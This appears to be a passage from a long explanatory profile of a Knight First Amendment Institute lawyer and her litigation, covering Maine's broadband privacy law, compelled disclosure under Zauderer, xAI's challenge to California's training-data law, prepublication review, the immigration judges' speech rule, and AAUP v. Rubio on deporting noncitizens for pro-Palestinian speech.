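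The providers could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of doctors' prescription records. The Court remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech. According to the brief, however, Vermont lost because it had aimed its law at drug companies' marketing, which the state found too persuasive, whereas Maine was not taking sides in any debate.

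This is a fair reading of *Sorrell*, but Krishnan's argument focuses on the moment when a customer gives data to the provider, while the providers wanted to protect what they did with it later, such as selling a profile of that customer to an advertiser. That later use looks more like communicating information. Krishnan acknowledged that Maine's law burdened it, but maintained that the law regulated the terms of the original exchange.

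She also warned that if all data were treated as speech, hospitals could challenge limits on selling patients' records, and the maker of a fitness tracker could claim a right to sell its customers' heart rate data. In her view, privacy also supports free expression, because people who feel watched are less willing to read and speak freely. The brief cites a 2010 federal survey in which 57 percent of Americans without broadband worried about their privacy online, though this does not show that the worry kept them offline.

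On 7 July 2020 Judge Lance Walker denied the industry's motion to strike down the law. According to Access Now's *ISPs lose a critical motion in Maine broadband privacy fight*, he applied intermediate scrutiny, so the law survived the motion under a stricter review than Krishnan had sought. New America's *OTI Welcomes Federal Court Decision To Uphold Maine Broadband Privacy Law* noted that the case was then due to move to the exchange of evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute now lists the case as concluded.

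### When the government can require disclosure

Privacy laws limit what companies do with information, and transparency laws require companies to publish it. The First Amendment generally protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced, but the Supreme Court relaxed the protection against compelled speech for some commercial disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

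Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those possible costs. Under the resulting test, a government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lawyers still dispute how far the test extends beyond advertising.

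The Florida and Texas laws raised that question for social media. Both prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting certain posts and required them to explain moderation decisions to affected users. NetChoice and another trade group challenged the laws, arguing that nearly any regulation affecting content moderation was unconstitutional. The states replied that moderation did not involve the First Amendment at all.

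Krishnan and four other Institute lawyers rejected both positions in a Supreme Court brief. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *In Cases Involving Florida and Texas Social Media Laws* (2023), they argued that moderation is a protected form of editorial judgment, so the Court should strike down both states' limits on removing posts. They also opposed Florida's explanation requirement because it demanded a detailed reason for every moderation decision, but defended Texas's much lighter requirement. Krishnan did not sign the Institute's earlier lower-court brief on the Texas law (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2022).

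Goldman objected even to the lighter version. In *My SCOTUS Amicus Brief on Texas HB20's Unconstitutional Transparency Requirements*, Goldman (2022) pointed out that no law makes book publishers explain why they rejected a manuscript. In *My Amicus Brief in Moody v. NetChoice and NetChoice v. Paxton*, Goldman (2023) argued that duties to explain are a means of censorship and do not qualify for *Zauderer*'s lenient test. A state could, for instance, use such explanations to pressure a platform whose decisions it disliked. The Institute's answer depends on courts being able to tell a modest duty from an oppressive one.

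In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' rulings on both laws and sent the cases back, because those courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered. The majority agreed that platforms engage in expression when they choose and arrange posts in a feed. It did not decide whether either law's duty to explain was valid, but cited *Zauderer* and told the lower courts to ask whether the disclosures would unduly burden expression.

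### Training data and xAI

The same test is now at issue for AI. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from and whether they include copyrighted works or personal information.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in late 2025. The company says that its choice of data gives it an advantage over competitors, that the data are valuable "precisely because they are not public", and that California is forcing it to speak (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

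xAI's claim about secrecy is also relevant to the First Amendment test, because a disclosure duty that destroys a valuable secret could be unduly burdensome, and a company cannot make the information secret again if it later wins. xAI also has a helpful precedent in its sister company X's challenge to a California law on reporting about content moderation. NYU Engelberg Center's *First Amendment and Internet Law Scholars Urge the Ninth Circuit to Protect* describes how a group of scholars urged the court to apply *Zauderer* in that case. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit instead ruled for X, holding that the disputed provisions would make companies express views on contested subjects such as hate speech.

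AB 2013 is easier to defend on that point, because the origin of a dataset is a fact about a product. A summary also reveals less than the data themselves, although xAI might benefit from keeping even the names of its sources secret. In March 2026 the district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the company during the case, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

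On 22 July 2026, the Institute filed a brief supporting California on the First Amendment claim. According to the Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, it argued for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and said that AB 2013 helps people understand AI systems and "does not appear to impose an undue burden" on xAI's speech. This position is consistent with its support for Texas's duty to explain and its opposition to Florida's.

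The Knight First Amendment Institute lists the lawyers on the xAI brief as Stephany Kim, Jake Karr, Xiangnong (George) Wang and Alex Abdo; Krishnan is not among them. In August 2026 the two sides were still filing briefs, and the Ninth Circuit had not ruled.

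## Suits against government limits on speech

In her suits against the US government, Krishnan has mostly represented people it has special power over. Former intelligence officers have promised to submit their writing for approval, immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and the government can deport noncitizens. In each case, the government has relied on that power to defend speech restrictions it could not place on ordinary citizens.

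### Prepublication review

People who take jobs with access to secrets at the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other agencies sign agreements to submit their later writing for review. The duty usually lasts for life and can cover op-eds and novels as well as memoirs. Reviewers look for classified information, often consult other agencies, and tell the author what to delete. An author who disagrees can appeal within the agency and then sue. Authors who publish without approval may lose all the money their books earn. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court awarded the government the proceeds of a former CIA officer's book about the fall of Saigon, although the government did not claim in that case that the book revealed any secrets.

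The Institute and the ACLU sued in April 2019 on behalf of five former officials, and Krishnan was one of the lawyers. One of the officials, former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had written a book about the abuse of prisoners after the September 11 attacks. Reviewers held it for months and demanded more than a hundred deletions.

The plaintiffs accepted that the government may protect genuine secrets. They objected that the agencies' standards were vague, that reviewers had no binding deadlines, and that authors could not get a prompt ruling from a judge. They argued that these faults made the system an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government answered that the Supreme Court had settled the matter in *Snepp* by approving reasonable restrictions on people who accept positions of trust.

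A federal judge in Maryland dismissed the case in April 2020. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, affirmed the dismissal in June 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022. Because the case never went to trial, no court heard evidence on how long reviews took or how often reviewers cut harmless material.

Krishnan and her colleagues wanted the duty to submit to depend on how much secret information a person had seen. Reviewers would have firm deadlines and clear grounds for deletions, and authors could get a quick decision from a court. After the defeat, such changes would probably have to come from Congress or the agencies themselves.

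### The immigration judges

Immigration judges decide whether noncitizens may stay in the country, but they are employees of the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review and lack the independence of other federal judges. Since October 2021 they have needed a supervisor's approval before giving public speeches about their official duties, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026). The Office says the rule is meant to keep speech that might seem to carry its "imprimatur" consistent with its official positions.

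The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Federal Policy Silencing Immigration Judges* (2026) describes the policy more severely, as a ban on judges speaking publicly about immigration or their agency, even in a personal capacity. In more than six years of litigation, the courts have not decided which description is right.

The Institute sued on behalf of the National Association of Immigration Judges in 2020, claiming violations of the First and Fifth Amendments, but the two sides have instead argued about where the judges must bring their complaint. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, federal employees must take most workplace grievances to the Merit Systems Protection Board or the Special Counsel before a court can step in. The association accepted that the Act keeps covered claims out of the ordinary federal courts, but argued that the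 Act did not cover its members' constitutional claims. A district court disagreed and dismissed the case in 2023.

In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived the suit, for a different reason than the one the association had given. It agreed with the district court that the Act covered the claims. But President Trump had removed the Special Counsel and two members of the Board, leaving the Board without enough members to decide cases. The appeals court doubted that the system still worked as Congress had intended, and told the district court to find out, because the judges might be free to sue if the system did not.

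On 26 May 2026 the Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion, solely because neither side had raised that theory and the Fourth Circuit had not asked them for arguments about it. The theory appealed to common sense, since it is hard to require employees to use a tribunal that cannot rule, but the Court explained that courts decide the questions the parties bring them. The association's earlier concession counted against it, because it had argued only that its own claims fell outside the Act, while the Fourth Circuit had asked whether the Act might no longer channel any claims at all.

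Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote that the Fourth Circuit was also wrong about the law, because a president's decision to remove officials does not change what a statute means. The other justices did not address that point, and none of them decided whether the speech rule is constitutional.

Krishnan was counsel of record for the National Association of Immigration Judges, the lawyer formally responsible for its case in the Supreme Court. She held that role for both the government's petition and the association's own, *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Margolin* (2026). The association had asked the justices to let employees challenge broad prior restraints directly in court. They refused to hear that question and gave no reasons. Alex Abdo, the Institute's litigation director, said the administrative route was "cumbersome and potentially futile".

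The case returned to the Fourth Circuit. The association presumably didn't get the ruling it wanted there, since the association went back to the Supreme Court in November. The judges still have no court decision protecting them from the rule.

### Deportation for pro-Palestinian advocacy

On 8 March 2025 immigration agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a recent Columbia graduate who had helped lead pro-Palestinian protests. Khalil held a green card and was married to a US citizen. On 25 March the Institute sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials on behalf of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its campus chapters and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA). The AAUP's podcast, AAUP Presents, calls Krishnan the lead attorney in the case.

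The plaintiffs in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* claimed that the government had a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizen students and faculty for pro-Palestinian advocacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that noncitizens stop speaking because they fear arrest, and that their US colleagues then lose the chance to hear their views on a major public issue. That loss gives American citizens their own grievance and helps explain why associations brought the suit. An association cannot be deported, so it can make its argument without waiting for a deportation case.

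The government relied mainly on two powers. The first lets the Secretary of State declare a noncitizen deportable if the person's presence could have serious foreign policy consequences. Congress generally barred its use against people for lawful beliefs or statements, unless the Secretary personally finds that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. The second lets officials revoke a visa at their discretion and contains no such protection for speech.

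Judge William Young of the federal court in Massachusetts held a nine-day trial in July 2025, with 15 witnesses and 250 exhibits. Young noted in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (2025) that the government could identify only four earlier uses of the foreign policy power, all in the 1990s and none over speech within the United States.

### How officials found their targets

The evidence came largely from the officials who had run the process. Peter Hatch headed an intelligence office within Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In March 2025 his superiors told the office to review the more than 5,000 people listed on Canary Mission, a website that profiles those it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch had not heard of the site before that month. More names came from Betar, a pro-Israel group, and from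 senior officials.

To get through the list quickly, the office formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts from units that handled areas such as counterterrorism and cybercrime. They wrote reports on about 200 protesters. According to First Amendment Watch, the reports included criminal and travel histories, press clippings, and social media posts about the person's activism or alleged links to Hamas.

The intelligence office sent some reports to Andre Watson, who led ICE's National Security Division, which decided whether to refer their subjects to the State Department. Krishnan cross-examined Watson on 17 July. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates* (2025), Watson admitted never having declined to make a referral and said that the letter about Khalil went out only a day before the arrest. Good Morning America reported that Watson had made 10 to 15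 referrals of student protesters, so most of the selection must have taken place before the files reached Watson.

At the State Department, John Armstrong, the senior official for consular affairs, could revoke visas directly but sent cases involving green card holders to Rubio. Armstrong had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and testified that society had a common understanding of it. He handled the case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an op-ed criticising the university's response to student resolutions on divestment. The Department of Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for terrorism, according to the memo recommending that Armstrong revoke her visa. Armstrong approved the recommendation and wrote "actions, not words" in the margin.

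The file on Yunseo Chung, a green card holder whom officials considered alongside Khalil, concerned more than speech. She faced charges including trespass and disorderly conduct over a demonstration at Barnard College, and Rubio cited her unlawful activity. But the referral letter also relied on Hamas-written flyers that protesters had handed out, without any evidence that Chung had distributed them.

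The plaintiffs had originally alleged that a social media surveillance programme called "Catch and Revoke" used AI to flag criticism of Israel, according to Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a Columbia University project that analyses free-speech rulings. The trial evidence includes a State Department cable of the same name, dated 28 February 2025, which instructed consular officers to monitor visa holders through law-enforcement systems and generally to revoke visas that their holders had misused. Later guidance covered screening applicants' social media.

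This is good evidence of online monitoring, but not of AI choosing the targets. In its account of the trial record, the American Association of University Professors' *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) describes analysts searching lists of names and does not repeat the allegation. Krishnan is the first-named lawyer from the Institute on the brief.

### The ruling and the remedy

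At the start of the trial, the government's lawyers conceded that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same First Amendment rights as citizens, but added that there were "nuances" involving national security, immigration and foreign policy. They denied that any such deportation policy existed.

On 30 September 2025 Young ruled against them on both points. He held that lawfully present noncitizens have the same freedom of speech as citizens, and found that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had acted "deliberately and with purposeful aforethought" to chill it. He found that the evidence met a higher standard of proof than civil cases normally require. He also held that the policy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, because the agencies had abandoned without explanation 2021 guidance that told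 immigration officers not to hold protected speech against noncitizens.

Several professors had testified that the arrests led them to limit their speech or travel. Nadje Al-Ali, a Middle East specialist at Brown University and a green card holder, cancelled research trips, stopped signing open letters and abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel. Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher at Northwestern University, held back an op-ed she had drafted. This testimony mattered because people usually cannot sue over a policy that has never been applied to them. Young accepted that the professors' fear was reasonable and that the associations could sue on their behalf.

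The argument about American colleagues was less successful. Young held that MESA had itself been injured because its members' silence harmed the scholarly discussion it exists to promote, but did not accept the AAUP's similar claim. Young also rejected the argument that officials' public threats were a separate violation, because the threats had not singled out the plaintiffs' members.

On 22 January 2026 Young declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. He refused the injunction the plaintiffs wanted and instead imposed what he called a sanction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, it covered noncitizens who had belonged to the AAUP or MESA from the day the suit was filed until the September ruling. If the government worsened such a member's immigration status, the member could go to court, and the judge would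 presume the change was retaliation. The Knight First Amendment Institute reports that the government could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence. The member's removal would stop while the case continued.

The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, suspended the sanction on 7 April. The plaintiffs had never asked for the sanction and did not oppose its suspension. They do not defend the sanction on appeal, partly because a member might spend weeks or months in detention before it helped. The rest of the order remains in force, so the policy is still void.

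### The arguments on appeal

The government argues that the courts should never have heard the case. It says the professors' fears are subjective, since none of them had been targeted, and that immigration law requires disputes over deportation to be raised in deportation proceedings. The plaintiffs reply that they are challenging a policy and that associations can never face such proceedings. Appeals courts have disagreed about how to read this part of immigration law in cases brought by individuals. The Third Circuit read it broadly in Khalil's own case, while in July 2026 the Fourth Circuit read it more narrowly in the case of Badar Khan Suri, another of the people whose files came out at trial. Krishnan's clients could lose on this issue even if the judges agree with them about free speech.

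On the First Amendment, the plaintiffs cite *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Supreme Court stopped the deportation of an Australian labour leader and stated that foreigners living in the United States have free speech and press rights. The Court decided the case by reading the deportation statute narrowly, so its holding is less clear on those rights than its statement. The government relies on *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), which allowed the deportation of former members of the Communist Party. The plaintiffs answer that courts at the time did not read the First Amendment as protecting citizens' membership of the party either, so the case created no special rule for noncitizens.

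The government's fallback argument relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and sued when officials refused him a visa. The Supreme Court recognised their interest in hearing him but upheld the refusal, requiring only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. The precedent is a problem for the plaintiffs because their suit invokes the same interest in hearing foreigners. They argue that the case differs because Mandel was outside the country, whereas their members live in the United States and have rights of their own. They add that a person's viewpoint is not a legitimate reason for punishment under any test. This is their stronger argument, since the government does not dispute on appeal that the policy discriminated by viewpoint.

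The plaintiffs have also appealed, asking for the injunction that Young refused. The government still denies that there was a policy and says it can keep using the same immigration powers. If it can, an order setting the policy aside may change little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Urges Appeals Court to Uphold Ruling Invalidating Trump Policy* gives this as the main reason for seeking an injunction. The government has argued that immigration law forbids such an injunction.

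The government made its latest filing on 29 October, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Government's Response and Reply* (2026). By late November the briefing was complete, but the First Circuit had not set a date for argument. In a separate case, Judge Noël Wise also held policies of deporting foreign students for their speech unconstitutional, as Spitalniak reported in August in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (2026).

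### The technology researchers

In its suit for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, the Institute applies the same theory to people who study online platforms. The safe harbor would protect these researchers from lawsuits, but noncitizens among them also need permission to enter or stay in the country. In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who were "complicit" in censoring Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026), the State Department had since used the policy to bar or seek to remove people, including leaders of the Coalition's member organisations. The Coalition said the campaign had spread to noncitizens who work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation and online safety.

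As in the professors' case, the plaintiff is an association, and it claims that the policy violates its US members' right to hear from and work with noncitizen colleagues. The government replied that the Coalition had suffered no injury and that the policy concerned what people did for foreign governments, not what they said.

At the hearing in May 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg pressed the government's lawyer to explain what counted as working for a foreign government. In *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court*, Radsch (2026) describes Boasberg asking whether anyone could challenge a hypothetical policy of deporting all redheads. The lawyer answered that each person could contest only the decision in their own case. Radsch belongs to the Coalition and openly sympathises with it. Still, the exchange shows why both suits challenge a policy,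 since someone who has stopped publishing out of fear has no individual decision to contest.

On 14 July Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by punishing one side of the debate about social media. The Coalition has asked the court to clarify the order, and the Knight First Amendment Institute lists that request as pending.

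Carrie DeCell, another senior staff attorney at the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued the motion, according to the Institute. It is unclear whether Krishnan has worked on the case, but she and her co-counsel cited Boasberg's ruling in their August brief for the professors. They used it to support their claim that courts can review an immigration policy as a whole, and as evidence that the government had begun using the same arguments against critics of social media companies.
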